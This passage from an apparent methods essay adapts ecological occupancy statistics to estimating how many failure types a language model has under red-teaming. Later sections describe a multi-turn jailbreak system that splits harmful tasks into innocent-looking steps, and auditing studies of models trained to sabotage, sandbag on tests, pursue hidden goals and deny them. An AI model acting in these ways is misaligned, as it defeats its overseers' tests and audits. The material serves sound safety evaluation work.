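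The overstatement can be large. Suppose a campaign of 100 prompts finds a working approach for 30% of vulnerable types, and in each success the attacker reuses the approach and gets about 17 harmful answers. Across all campaigns against vulnerable types, about 5% of prompts succeed. If the prompts were independent, the chance that all 100 would fail against a vulnerable type would be 0.95^100, or 0.6%, but the true chance is 70%.

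If half of all types are vulnerable, one failed campaign should lower the probability that a type is vulnerable from 50% to 41%. An analyst who counts that campaign as 100 independent surveys would lower it to 0.6% and conclude that the type is almost certainly safe.

### How much a group of similar prompts is worth

Many test sets contain groups of related prompts, such as paraphrases of one question. These are not full repeats, but they usually provide more information than a single prompt. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

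design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent prompts that would provide the same precision. If ρ is zero, the design effect is one, so the effective sample size equals the number of prompts. If ρ is one, all prompts in a group give the same result, so each group counts as one prompt.

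Kaur gives an example with 520 prompts in groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. With groups of ten, the design effect is 1.9 and the equivalent number is about 274.

The formula gives the correct variance of an average, but Kaur cautions that the effective sample size gives only an approximate chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own success rate, accounts for the clustering directly. A red team also has to estimate ρ from its own results, which is hard when almost no attempts succeed.

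### Tigers that walk along the trail

Ecologists have models for surveys whose results are correlated because of their order. In southwestern India, surveyors looked for tiger tracks and droppings along forest trails in 205 grid cells of 188 square kilometres each. They treated every kilometre of trail as a repeat survey of the cell. But a tiger on one kilometre of trail often continues onto the next, so signs on one kilometre make signs on the next more likely.

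Hines, Nichols and colleagues (2010), in *Tigers on Trails*, split detection into two steps. In an occupied cell, the probability that tigers have used a given kilometre is *u*₁ if they used the previous one and *u*₀ if they didn't. If they have used it, surveyors find a sign with probability *p*. For the first two kilometres of a trail, the probability of finding signs only on the second is

Pr(01) = ψ × [(1 − *u*₀)*u*₀ + *u*₀(1 − *p*)*u*₁] × *p*.

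The first term in the brackets is for tigers that used only the second kilometre. The second term is for tigers that used both kilometres, but the surveyors missed their signs on the first kilometre.

Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 200 cells, ten kilometres of trail per cell and a true ψ of 0.75. Tigers were five times as likely to use a kilometre if they had used the one before (0.5 compared with 0.1). The basic occupancy model underestimated ψ by about 30%, because the runs of signs made detection seem more reliable than it was. The new model overestimated ψ by less than 2%, although the fitting procedure failed on about 150 datasets. When tigers were no more likely to use a kilometre after using the one before, the basic model was accurate and the new one failed to fit almost a quarter of the time.

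In the real survey, surveyors found tiger signs in 36% of the cells. The new model estimated that tigers occupied 50% to 57% of the cells, depending on whether it accounted for habitat. The basic model gave lower estimates and fitted much worse. The estimated chance that tigers used a kilometre was 0.79 if they had used the previous one and 0.07 if they hadn't.

Prompts within a campaign can come in similar runs because an attacker who finds a working approach tends to keep using it. A red team that records the order of its prompts could try the same model. But the model assumes that *u*₀ and *u*₁ stay constant, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may become more likely to succeed as the campaign continues.

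A simpler solution is to combine neighbouring surveys until the correlation is small. Guillera-Arroita (2012), in *Occupancy modelling*, did this for a tiger survey in Sumatra by merging one-kilometre stretches of trail into five-kilometre ones. Using four or six kilometres instead made little difference to the results. Counting a whole red-teaming campaign as one survey is the same solution, except that it combines all the surveys in the campaign.

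### Prompts as water samples and responses as laboratory tests

Combining all results into campaigns discards information about where detection fails. A red team that tests several prompts and samples each one several times can use a more detailed model, which ecologists apply to environmental DNA (genetic material that animals leave in water or soil).

*Environmental DNA (eDNA) Sampling Improves Occurrence and Detection Estimates* used this model to look for invasive Burmese pythons in southern Florida. The researchers collected several water samples at each location and ran several laboratory tests on each sample. A location can contain python DNA that a particular sample doesn't pick up, and a test can miss DNA that is in the sample. The model therefore has three levels, each of which has a counterpart in red teaming:

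| Environmental DNA | Red teaming | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The site contains the species' DNA | The request type has the failure | ψ |
| A water sample contains DNA, if the site does | A prompt can work, if the type has the failure | *w* |
| A laboratory test detects DNA, if the sample contains it | A response is harmful, if the prompt can work | *p* |

For a vulnerable type, *K* responses to a prompt can all be harmless in two ways. Either the prompt can't work, which has probability 1 − *w*, or it can work but every response happened to be harmless, which has probability *w*(1 − *p*)^*K*. If the red team tries *J* independent prompts for each type, the probability that it sees no harmful response at all is

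Pr(no detections) = ψ[1 − *w* + *w*(1 − *p*)^*K*]^*J* + (1 − ψ).

Estimating all three probabilities requires at least two prompts per type and two responses per prompt. In the earlier example, 2.5% of all responses are harmful. The rate rises to 5% for a new prompt after a different prompt for the same type has succeeded, and to 50%, which is *p*, for another response to a prompt that has already succeeded. Dividing 5% by 50% gives *w* = 0.10, and dividing 2.5% by 5% gives ψ = 0.50, so the nested model recovers the values that the basic model missed.

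A repeat-survey design can also have more levels. *Accounting for observation processes across multiple levels of uncertainty*, a study of wild pigs, adds a level for extracting DNA from the sample before testing the DNA. A red team could add a level for the approach, with several prompts for each approach and several responses to each prompt.

The nested model assumes that some prompts can't work at all and that the rest all have the same *p*. Real prompts probably have a range of success rates, so unequal detectability can cause problems again at the prompt level. The model also assumes no false detections. *Validating metabarcoding-based biodiversity assessments with multi-species occupancy models* applies a version of the model to coastal marine DNA and relies on strict filtering of the genetic data to make false detections less likely.

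### Dividing 100 responses among prompts

The same formula can be used to decide how to divide a fixed number of responses. Suppose a request type is vulnerable, 10% of prompts can work, and each response to a working prompt has a 50% chance of being harmful. The red team can collect 100 responses.

| Prompts | Responses to each | Chance of finding the failure | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
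| 100 | 1 | 99% | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 98% | 68 |
| 20 | 5 | 87% | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 65% | 19 |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 2 |

If the red team samples a single prompt 100 times, it has a 10% chance of having chosen a prompt that works, and the 99 responses after the first barely help. If it uses ten prompts, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of them can work, so sampling them more often cannot raise detection above 65%.

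The last column uses the design effect. Two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of about 0.47 here, so the design effect for ten responses per prompt is about 5.3. Nineteen independent responses, each with a 5% chance of success, would find the failure 62% of the time, close to the exact 65%.

Using each prompt once also merges the two lower levels of the nested model into a single detection probability of *wp*, or 0.05, so the basic occupancy model gives a valid estimate of ψ. The red team can no longer tell whether detection is low because few prompts can work or because working prompts often fail, but it doesn't need to know this to estimate how many types are vulnerable.

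If new prompts are expensive, however, as when a person writes them by hand, a few responses to each are worth the small extra cost. Suppose that writing a prompt costs as much as 20 responses and the budget would cover 300 responses. Fourteen prompts with one response each would find the failure 51% of the time, twelve prompts with five responses each would find it 71% of the time, and ten prompts with ten responses each would find it 65% of the time.

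### When the system changes between surveys

Repeated surveys take time, and closure requires the site to stay the same throughout. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are fixed within a version. But people usually use a model through a website or another service, and the company running that service can change the filters, the system prompt or the model itself without announcing it.

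Such changes can matter a lot even if the weights stay the same. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent (a language model that can use software tools) built on the open model Qwen3-Next. Adding a safety prompt reduced the agent's score for completing harmful tasks in English by 38.9%. A moderation filter from OpenAI reduced it by 12.5%, and one from Meta by 3.8%. If a company added that safety prompt between two campaigns, the second campaign would test a different system.

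*Accounting for imperfect detection in estimates of yearly site occupancy* (Hedlin and Franke, 2017) describes a similar problem with gyrfalcons, which are large Arctic falcons. If a nest fails and the adults leave, surveyors will find nothing on later visits that season. These empty visits lower the model's estimate of the detection probability, so it overestimates how many sites are occupied.

Suppose that 60 of 100 request types are vulnerable and that each red-team campaign breaks a vulnerable type with probability *p* = 0.5. After the first campaign, a silent update fixes 30 of the 60 at random. The expected number of types broken is 30 in the first campaign, 15 in the second and 7.5 in both. If the analyst assumes that *p* was the same in both campaigns, the estimate of ψ is 0.225²/0.075, or about 0.68, which is higher than the true share before the update (0.60) and more than twice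 the share after it (0.30). Allowing *p* to differ between campaigns lowers the estimate to 0.60, which matches the share before the update but is still twice the share in the current system.

Patches cause a more serious problem if the developer makes them in response to the red team's discoveries. In the worked example with 100 types and four campaigns, the red team broke 38 types, 17 of them more than once. If the developer had fixed each type as soon as a campaign broke it, each of the 38 would have been broken exactly once. The estimate of ψ would then rise from 0.51 to 1, making the system look vulnerable to every type even though the patches had worked. This happens because, under the model, a lack of repeat successes is evidence of very poor detection.

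The solution is to record campaigns after a patch as missing instead of as failures to find anything. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction*, treat later surveys of a site as missing if surveyors don't return after a detection.

Silent updates are harder to handle because the red team may not know when they happened. Researchers who can download the weights and run the model themselves avoid the problem. Others could send a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and look for a sudden change in the answers. Hedlin and Franke suggest fitting the repeat visits into shorter periods, during which a change is less likely. Short periods are easier for automated red teams, which can run many campaigns in a day, than for field surveyors who have to travel to a cliff in the Arctic.

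### Testing several versions of a model

Developers also change their models on purpose, and want to know whether a new version has fewer failures. The statistical model that MacKenzie and colleagues introduced in 2003 is designed for this kind of comparison. It divides a study into periods and assumes that a site can gain or lose the species between periods but not within one. Surveyors visit the sites repeatedly in each period. For red teams, each version of the language model could be one period, with several campaigns against each version.

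The model adds two probabilities. An occupied site loses the species before the next period with probability ε (epsilon), which ecologists call local extinction. An unoccupied site gains it with probability γ (gamma), called colonization. In red teaming, ε is the probability that an update removes a failure, and γ is the probability that it introduces one. The share of vulnerable sites in the second period is then

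ψ₂ = ψ₁(1 − ε) + (1 − ψ₁)γ.

If one survey out of three finds the failure in the first version and none does in the second, the history is 010 000. Its probability, with the same *p* throughout, is

Pr(010 000) = ψ₁(1 − *p*)*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − ε) × (1 − *p*)³ + ε].

The bracket accounts for the two possible explanations for the zeros in the second version. Either the failure is still there and three surveys missed it, or the update removed it.

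Ignoring missed detections makes updates look better than they are. Suppose an update removes 30% of failures, and the red team runs four campaigns against each version with a *p* of 0.29. About 48% of the types it broke in the old version will go unbroken in all four campaigns against the new one, but only 63% of these apparent fixes are real.

MacKenzie and colleagues found the same kind of error in data on northern spotted owls in California. In the raw records for four successive pairs of years, owls appeared to have moved into 14%, 13%, 38% and 17% of the empty sites. The model's estimates were lower each time, at 13%, 11%, 32% and 12%, because some of the apparent arrivals were owls that surveyors had missed the year before. Most of these differences are small compared with the standard errors of 7 to 13 percentage points. In simulations, the estimates were largely unbiased unless detection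 was poor and surveys per period were few.

This model assumes that detecting something doesn't affect whether it later disappears. That usually holds for ponds, since hearing a toad doesn't remove it, but a developer who receives a red team's report will try to fix the failures in it. In the worked example, the red team broke 38 types and probably missed about 13 others that were vulnerable. If the developer fixes 80% of the reported failures and an unrelated change removes 10% of the missed ones, only about one of the 13 will disappear. Applying the 80% rate to the missed types would suggest that about ten had disappeared. The model allows ε to depend on recorded variables, so an analyst could estimate separate rates for failures the developer knew about and those it didn't.

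The choice of sites can also create a false trend. MacKenzie and Royle warn against surveying only places where the species once lived. Suppose that 50 of 100 request types are vulnerable, and that an update fixes ten of these but makes ten others vulnerable. The total is still 50, but a red team that retests only the original 50 will find at most 40 vulnerable types and may report an improvement. Retesting known jailbreaks from the last version is useful for checking whether old problems have returned, but it can't show whether the model is safer overall.

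*Multiseason occupancy models for correlated replicate surveys* (2014) combines this approach with the trail model of Hines and colleagues, for studies that have both correlated surveys and several periods.

### More request types or more campaigns

A red team with a fixed budget can test many request types a few times each or fewer types more often. MacKenzie and Royle worked out which division gives the most precise estimate of ψ. The table uses their variance formula for about 400 campaigns, with ψ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.3.

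| Request types | Campaigns per type | Standard error of ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.077 |
| 67 | 6 | 0.073 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.112 |

Six campaigns per type is the best choice. Ten is almost as good, but two is much worse because the estimate of *p* is then too uncertain to correct ψ reliably. With 20, *p* is well known, but the campaigns cover too few types. Guillera-Arroita likewise notes that having too few repeats is generally worse than having too many.

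The best number of surveys per site depends mainly on how hard the species (here, the failure) is to find. For ψ = 0.5, it is 18 if *p* is 0.1, but only 3 if *p* is 0.5. In most cases, the best design has a 0.85 to 0.95 probability of detecting the species at least once at an occupied site. The best number also depends on ψ. With a *p* of 0.3, it rises from 5 when 10% of sites are occupied to 10 when 90% are. If few sites have the species, most repeat visits go to sites with nothing to detect, so it is better to visit more sites.

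MacKenzie and Royle found that testing a few types repeatedly and hundreds of others only once seldom helps. When *p* was 0.3 or less, the best share of effort to spend on single visits was zero for every value of ψ they considered.

The first survey of a site can cost more than later ones because the red team may have to define the request type, find an expert and write criteria for the judge. If it costs ten times as much as each later survey, the best number of surveys in the example rises from six to eight. The best number also rises if the red team wants a precise estimate of *p*, perhaps to compare its own methods. In Guillera-Arroita's calculations, with a *p* of 0.5 and a ψ of 0.1, it rises from three to seven when the estimates of *p* and ψ matter equally.

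All of these results come from formulas for large samples. Guillera-Arroita, Ridout and Morgan (2010) examined designs with small samples, and Guillera-Arroita's thesis includes an example in which the formulas fail. The goal was to estimate ψ with a typical error of at most 0.075, when ψ is about 0.2 and *p* about 0.3. The formulas give a design of 41 sites with five surveys each, or 205 surveys in total. In simulations, this design had a typical error of 0.139, almost twice the limit. A design with 43 sites and seven surveys each met the goal, but required 301 surveys.

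A red team planning a study of this size should therefore simulate it first. The team also has to guess ψ and *p* before it has any data, so a pilot study is valuable. Guillera-Arroita shows that a two-stage design, which uses the first results to decide how to allocate the remaining effort, can be more efficient than one fixed in advance.

### Stopping at the first success

Many red teams stop working on a request once they have broken it, since one success proves that the failure exists. Ecologists call this a removal design, because surveyors remove a site from their list after the first detection. No site can then have a second detection, so the estimate of *p* comes from how many surveys the first one took. Most detections come in the first survey or two if *p* is high, and are spread more evenly over the surveys if it is low.

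This is also what happens when an analyst records campaigns after a patch as missing. Suppose that, of the 38 broken types in the worked example, 15 broke in the first campaign, 10 in the second, 8 in the third and 5 in the fourth. The average is 2.08 campaigns. The estimate of *p* is the value that satisfies

1/*p* − *K*(1 − *p*)^*K* / [1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*] = 2.08,

with *K* = 4. The left side is the expected number of campaigns until the first success, among types that break within *K* campaigns. The solution is about 0.29, which gives a ψ of about 0.51, the same as before. The red team would have needed only 327 campaigns instead of 400. But the standard error of ψ is about 0.12, up from 0.08, so the estimate has lost a lot of precision for a fairly small saving.

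Stopping early is more efficient only if the red team spends the saved effort on types that resist the first few campaigns, because the main source of uncertainty is the chance that these types are vulnerable but missed. With ψ = 0.5, *p* = 0.3 and an average total of 400 campaigns, the red team can test about 122 types with a limit of four campaigns per type, but the standard error is 0.105. With a limit of eight, it can test only about 72 types, but the standard error falls to 0.066, which is lower than the 0.073 from the best design with a fixed number of campaigns.

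MacKenzie and Royle give an example in which the savings are larger. To estimate a ψ of about 0.7 with a standard error of 0.04, when *p* is about 0.4, a fixed design needs 183 sites with five surveys each, for a total of 915. Stopping at the first detection needs 152 sites with up to seven surveys each, for an average total of about 578. If each site can be surveyed at most five times, the average total rises to 703. For species that occupy fewer than about 30% of sites, the fixed design is usually slightly better, because surveyors can rarely stop early.

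MacKenzie and Royle also expect removal designs to be less robust, because their data allow fewer ways to study how detection varies. In a red team's records, a falling success rate could mean that the easy types broke first, that the attackers were getting tired or that an update had made the system safer. Repeat successes would help separate these explanations. As a compromise, they suggest spending perhaps half the effort on a fixed number of surveys and the rest on a removal design.

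### Discovery curves

Talokar and colleagues also stopped at the first success. Their automated system, STING, uses one language model to write an innocent-looking persona and a plan that splits a harmful task into steps. A second model follows the plan in a conversation with the target, adapting its messages to the replies. Two judges decide whether the target has refused and whether it has completed each step. STING tries up to ten plans per prompt, of at most ten turns each, and counts a jailbreak when the target completes every step of one plan.

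Each plan can reasonably count as one survey, because the attacker adapts within a plan. The plans are probably not fully independent, since the same model writes all of them and may leave out the same approaches each time. The 176 prompts in the test set aren't independent sites either, because they consist of four variants of each of 44 tasks. If results for variants of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 176 prompts would provide about as much information as 70 independent ones.

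For each target, Talokar and colleagues plot a discovery curve, which shows the share of prompts broken after one plan, after two, and so on. They calculate it with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics for estimating how long patients survive when some leave the study early. Here, every unbroken prompt stays in the study through all ten plans, so the curve is the running total of broken prompts divided by 176.

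Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery is the sum of the ten values on each curve. If the first plan breaks half of the prompts and no later plan breaks any more, the total is 5. If the same half break only on the tenth plan, the total is 0.5. The attack success rate is 50% in both cases, but the second system takes ten times as many plans to reach it.

A discovery curve describes what happened within the budget but doesn't estimate how many of the unbroken prompts could break later. An occupancy model assumes a shape for the curve. If each plan counts as one survey, the curve should follow the formula for the expected observed share, rising quickly at first and then flattening at ψ.

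Ecologists use a continuous version when they record the time until the first detection. If signs of a species turn up at a constant rate λ at occupied sites, the share of sites with no detection after time *t* is ψe^(−λ*t*) + (1 − ψ). These times provide information about detectability, so one long visit per site can be enough to estimate ψ. Guillera-Arroita's thesis develops related models for surveyors who record every sign along a trail during a single visit. For a red team, the equivalent would be the number of prompts until the first success in a single campaign. But a constant rate is a strong assumption when the attacker learns during the campaign, and an error in it would directly affect the estimate of ψ.

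The choice of curve shape matters most when extrapolating beyond the data. Ten plans may be too few to show whether a curve is about to flatten or will keep rising slowly, just as four campaigns per type were too few to distinguish the basic occupancy model from the beta-binomial. Running 100 plans on a random subset of the prompts would give a better idea.

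## Detection covariates and models known to have the failure

Some attempts are more likely to find a failure than others, and a red team often knows why. For example, an expert with a week should break more types of request than a beginner with an hour. Ecologists add such information to an occupancy model as covariates, which are recorded variables that affect presence or detection. A red team can also measure its detection probability directly by testing a language model that certainly has the failure because someone trained it in on purpose. Ecologists rarely have a known case like this to test.

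### The equations for presence and detection

An occupancy model with covariates has one equation for presence and another for detection. For site *i* and survey *j*,

logit(ψᵢ) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ᵢ + β₂*x*₂ᵢ + …

logit(*p*ᵢⱼ) = α₀ + α₁*w*₁ᵢⱼ + α₂*w*₂ᵢⱼ + …

The *x* variables describe the site and the *w* variables describe the survey. In *Scaling multi-species occupancy models to large citizen science datasets*, Ingram, Vukcevic and Golding (2022) fitted equations like these to eBird, a database of birdwatchers' sightings. Their site variables mostly described climate, and they gave the time of day and the time spent birdwatching as examples of survey variables.

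The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Modeling the logit keeps every probability between zero and one, and each coefficient then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose a beginner's campaign has a 10% chance of breaking a vulnerable type of request, and the coefficient for expertise is 1.35. An expert's odds are then about 3.9 (*e*^1.35) times as high, so the expert's chance is 30%. On an easier type, where a beginner has a 50% chance, the same coefficient gives the expert a 79% chance.

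A variable that changes between surveys of the same site can only go in the equation for *p*, because the model assumes the site's status stays fixed. A variable that describes the site can go in either equation or both.

| Variable | Equation | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker skill | *p* | Record it for each campaign |
| Method family, such as role-play or automated search | *p* | May suit some topics better than others |
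| Budget and number of turns | *p* | Longer campaigns have more chances to succeed |
| Language of the prompts | *p* | Belongs in the site definition if each language is a separate site |
| Temperature | *p* | Belongs in the site definition if the product fixes it |
| Access to the model's internals | *p* | Ordinary users may not have it |
| Topic of the request | ψ, perhaps *p* | Attackers may know some topics better |
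| Training method and model size | ψ, perhaps *p* | Usable only if the sites include several models |

The equation for ψ excludes the attacker variables because the definition of presence already specifies an attacker and a budget. A more skilled red team finds more of the vulnerable types, but it doesn't make more types vulnerable to the attacker in the definition.

Covariates account for the part of heterogeneity that the red team can explain, and they give each unbroken type its own estimate of the chance that it is vulnerable. Suppose half of all types are vulnerable. With the detection probabilities above, a type that has survived four campaigns by beginners still has a 40% chance of being vulnerable, compared with 19% if experts ran all four.

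Each extra coefficient needs data, and most red teams have few successes. Ingram and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing hundreds of bird species together. They assumed that each species' detection coefficients came from a shared distribution, so the estimates for a rarely seen species moved towards the average for all species. Their best version predicted new sightings somewhat better than separate models for each species, and the advantage was largest for rarely observed birds. A red team could treat failure modes like species, but if a failure is rare in the records because it is unusually well hidden, moving its estimate towards the average would make it seem easier to find than it is.

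### When a safety filter affects both

A filter that screens responses can change both ψ and *p*. It may block every harmful answer to some types of request, which removes the failure from those sites. For other types it may let an occasional harmful answer through, which makes the failure harder to find.

Suppose a red team tests 100 types of request on a product with and without a filter, and treats each type in each version as a site. Without the filter, 60 types are vulnerable and a campaign has a 50% chance of breaking each one. The table compares a filter that fixes half of these types with one that fixes none but halves the campaign's chance of breaking each one.

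| | No filter | Filter fixes half of the vulnerable types | Filter halves the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| *p* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Types broken, one campaign each | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Two campaigns: broken twice | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Two campaigns: broken once | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Two campaigns: never broken | 55 | 77.5 | 73.75 |

The first filter has a coefficient of −1.25 in the equation for ψ and zero in the equation for *p*. The second has zero for ψ and −1.10 for *p*. One campaign per type can't distinguish them, because with either filter the red team breaks 15 types instead of 30. Two campaigns can in principle, since the first filter should leave twice as many types that are broken both times as the second. But with 100 types, the standard error of ψ under the second filter is about 0.24, so the red team could easily mistake a ψ of 0.6 for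 0.3. Four campaigns per type reduce the standard error to about 0.10.

More campaigns don't help if the filter always changes along with something else. If experts attack only the unfiltered version and beginners attack only the filtered one, no analysis can show how much of a fall in *p* comes from the filter. Both groups need to attack both versions. Timing also matters, because if the company switches the filter on halfway through the campaigns against each type, the filter becomes a survey variable, and its whole effect is counted as a change in *p*, even if the filter removed some failures completely.

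A filter can also affect types unequally. If it has no effect on half of the vulnerable types and cuts the chance of success on the others to one in a million, the results will look the same as if it had fixed the others. As before, a threshold for presence avoids this problem.

### A mixed model of attacks with images

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used covariates to analyse real attacks on models that accept images as well as text. They had 26 red teamers write 726 prompts that sought help with illegal activities, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts included an image, and each of these had a text-only partner that used the same attack strategy. They gave every prompt once to each of four models and collected 2,904 responses. Seventeen annotators rated how harmful the responses were on a five-point scale, without knowing which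 model had produced each one. Each response got about 16 ratings.

| Model | Attack success rate with an image | Text only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | 19% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | 39% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | 62% |

Van Doren and Ford expected images to make attacks more effective, but this was true only for Qwen. They analysed the results with a logistic mixed model, which combines ordinary coefficients with random effects:

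logit(chance of success) = effects of model, image use, strategy, topic and image method + prompt effect + annotator effect.

The analysis also let the effect of images differ between models. The mixed model gives each prompt or annotator a separate adjustment, called a random effect. It assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width.

After these adjustments, role-play prompts had an estimated 28.5% chance of success, compared with 8.7% for prompts that added noise or distractions. Role-play was the only named strategy whose success rate clearly differed from that of adding noise. Prompts about disinformation succeeded more often (24.4%) than prompts about illegal activities (14.4%).

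Prompts also varied widely in ways these variables don't explain. The prompt effects had a standard deviation of 1.92, so a prompt one standard deviation above average had nearly seven times the odds of success of an average one. For GPT-4o, the chance of success was about 7% with an average prompt, 33% with a prompt one standard deviation above average, and 1% with a prompt one standard deviation below. Annotators differed much less, with a standard deviation of 0.66. The analysis did not include an effect for who wrote each prompt, so attacker skill may account for some of the variation between prompts.

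The published standard errors probably understate the uncertainty in the differences between models. The fitted statistical model has a log-likelihood of −16,515. Guessing 50% every time for 2,904 yes-or-no outcomes would give about −2,013, so the analysis must have treated each rating as a separate observation, and it included no effect for individual responses. Sixteen ratings of the same harmful response therefore count almost as 16 pieces of evidence about the language model that produced it, although that model might have refused on another try.

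This analysis estimates the chance that an attack succeeds, which depends on both whether the model has the failure and whether the prompt triggers it. Van Doren and Ford sampled one response per prompt from each model, and the 16 ratings are repeated judgements of that response, not repeated attacks. A low success rate for Claude could therefore mean that it has fewer failures or that its failures are harder to trigger. The equation also never gives a probability of exactly zero, so a prompt that can't work gets a very low prompt effect instead of its own category.

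The paired prompts could support a rough occupancy analysis. Each pair makes the same kind of request twice, so treating each pair on each model as a site would give 1,452 sites (363 pairs on four models) with two attempts each. The number of sites where both attempts succeeded would help estimate *p*. But the two prompts in a pair share an author, a strategy and often most of their wording, so they are far from independent. As with repeated responses to one prompt, the estimate of ψ would probably be too low.

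### Measuring detection with a positive control

A positive control is a model known to have the failure. If a red team runs 50 campaigns against it and 20 find the failure, the estimate of *p* is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.07. To do the same, an ecologist would need ponds where toads are known to live from evidence other than the survey method being tested.

A positive control makes it possible to estimate ψ with only one survey per site. In an earlier example, a red team tried 100 types of request once each and broke 20, which showed only that ψ*p* was near 0.2. If the control gives a *p* of 0.4, the estimate of ψ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.13. The control provides the outside information that MacKenzie and Royle said such a study would need.

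Kaur argues that a red team can't interpret a null result unless it has measured its detection rate on a positive control. Kaur adds that laboratories often build models that could serve as controls but almost never report their detection rates on them.

Researchers have published several detection rates from auditing games, in which one group trains models to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in Anthropic's hidden-objective game discovered a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its reward system. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

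In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of tests on each model. A human auditor then had two hours to examine the results, and classified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but lost these cases when it averaged and summarized thousands of transcripts.

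The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game with FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities during tests. Two were, but the team missed one of them and wrongly accused all three benign models. After it was allowed to train the models, the team found the one it had missed, but it classified only two of the five correctly.

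| Test | Searcher | Known failures found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective game | Four human teams, one model | 3 of 4 teams | 19% to 99% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | Automated agent | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Saboteur audit | Human with an agent | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Saboteur audit | Agent alone | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Sandbagging game, first phase | One human team | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |

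These intervals are very wide even though they treat each result as an independent trial. Taylor and colleagues say their games are too small to estimate a detection rate. The sandbagging game also shows why a red team needs to be tested on benign models as well as positive controls, since a team that accuses every model will find every real case.

### What AuditBench shows about detection

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two further methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four models for each behaviour.

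An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each examination and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of examinations using only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool raised the rate to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession, so a single coefficient for "access to internals" would hide this difference.

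The effect of the method also depends on the topic. The agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 examinations by ordinary conversation, but in only 37 of 64 when it also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program. For a tendency to defer to users who are wrong, the transcripts raised the agent's successes from 17 to 41. Two ordinary examinations would both miss the deference about 54% of the time, compared with 26% for one ordinary examination and one with Petri. The mixed pair is slightly worse for animal welfare, but still misses it less than 3% of the time. Varying the method can therefore make detection more even across failures, which reduces the bias from heterogeneity.

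AuditBench can also test the basic occupancy model, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the true ψ is therefore one. The agent's success rate using ordinary conversation was 94% for animal welfare and averaged 31% for the other 13 behaviours. Even if those 13 were all equally hard to find, the formula for two surveys would give an expected estimate of ψ of only 0.83. Any differences among them would lower it further. An analyst relying on this estimate would conclude that at least a sixth of the models had no hidden behaviour.

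### Whether implanted failures are as hard to find as natural ones

A positive control is useful only if its detection rate also applies to failures that nobody introduced deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training on one behaviour can leave a clear trace. A failure that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave a more diffuse trace. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteur models to escape detection. The models also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

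Implanted failures can also be harder to find than accidental ones, because the people who train the models may be trying to defeat the auditors, as they were in the sandbagging game. Treutlein and colleagues' benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs stood out less than they would have in a normal audit.

The AuditBench results show how much the choice of control can matter. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of examinations of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of those of the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them. Suppose an auditor examines many new models once each and finds a hidden behaviour in 10% of them. The estimate of ψ is about 0.19 with the easiest group as the control and about 0.45 with the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody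 knows which kind of training best represents future models, so an auditor should report the estimate for several controls.

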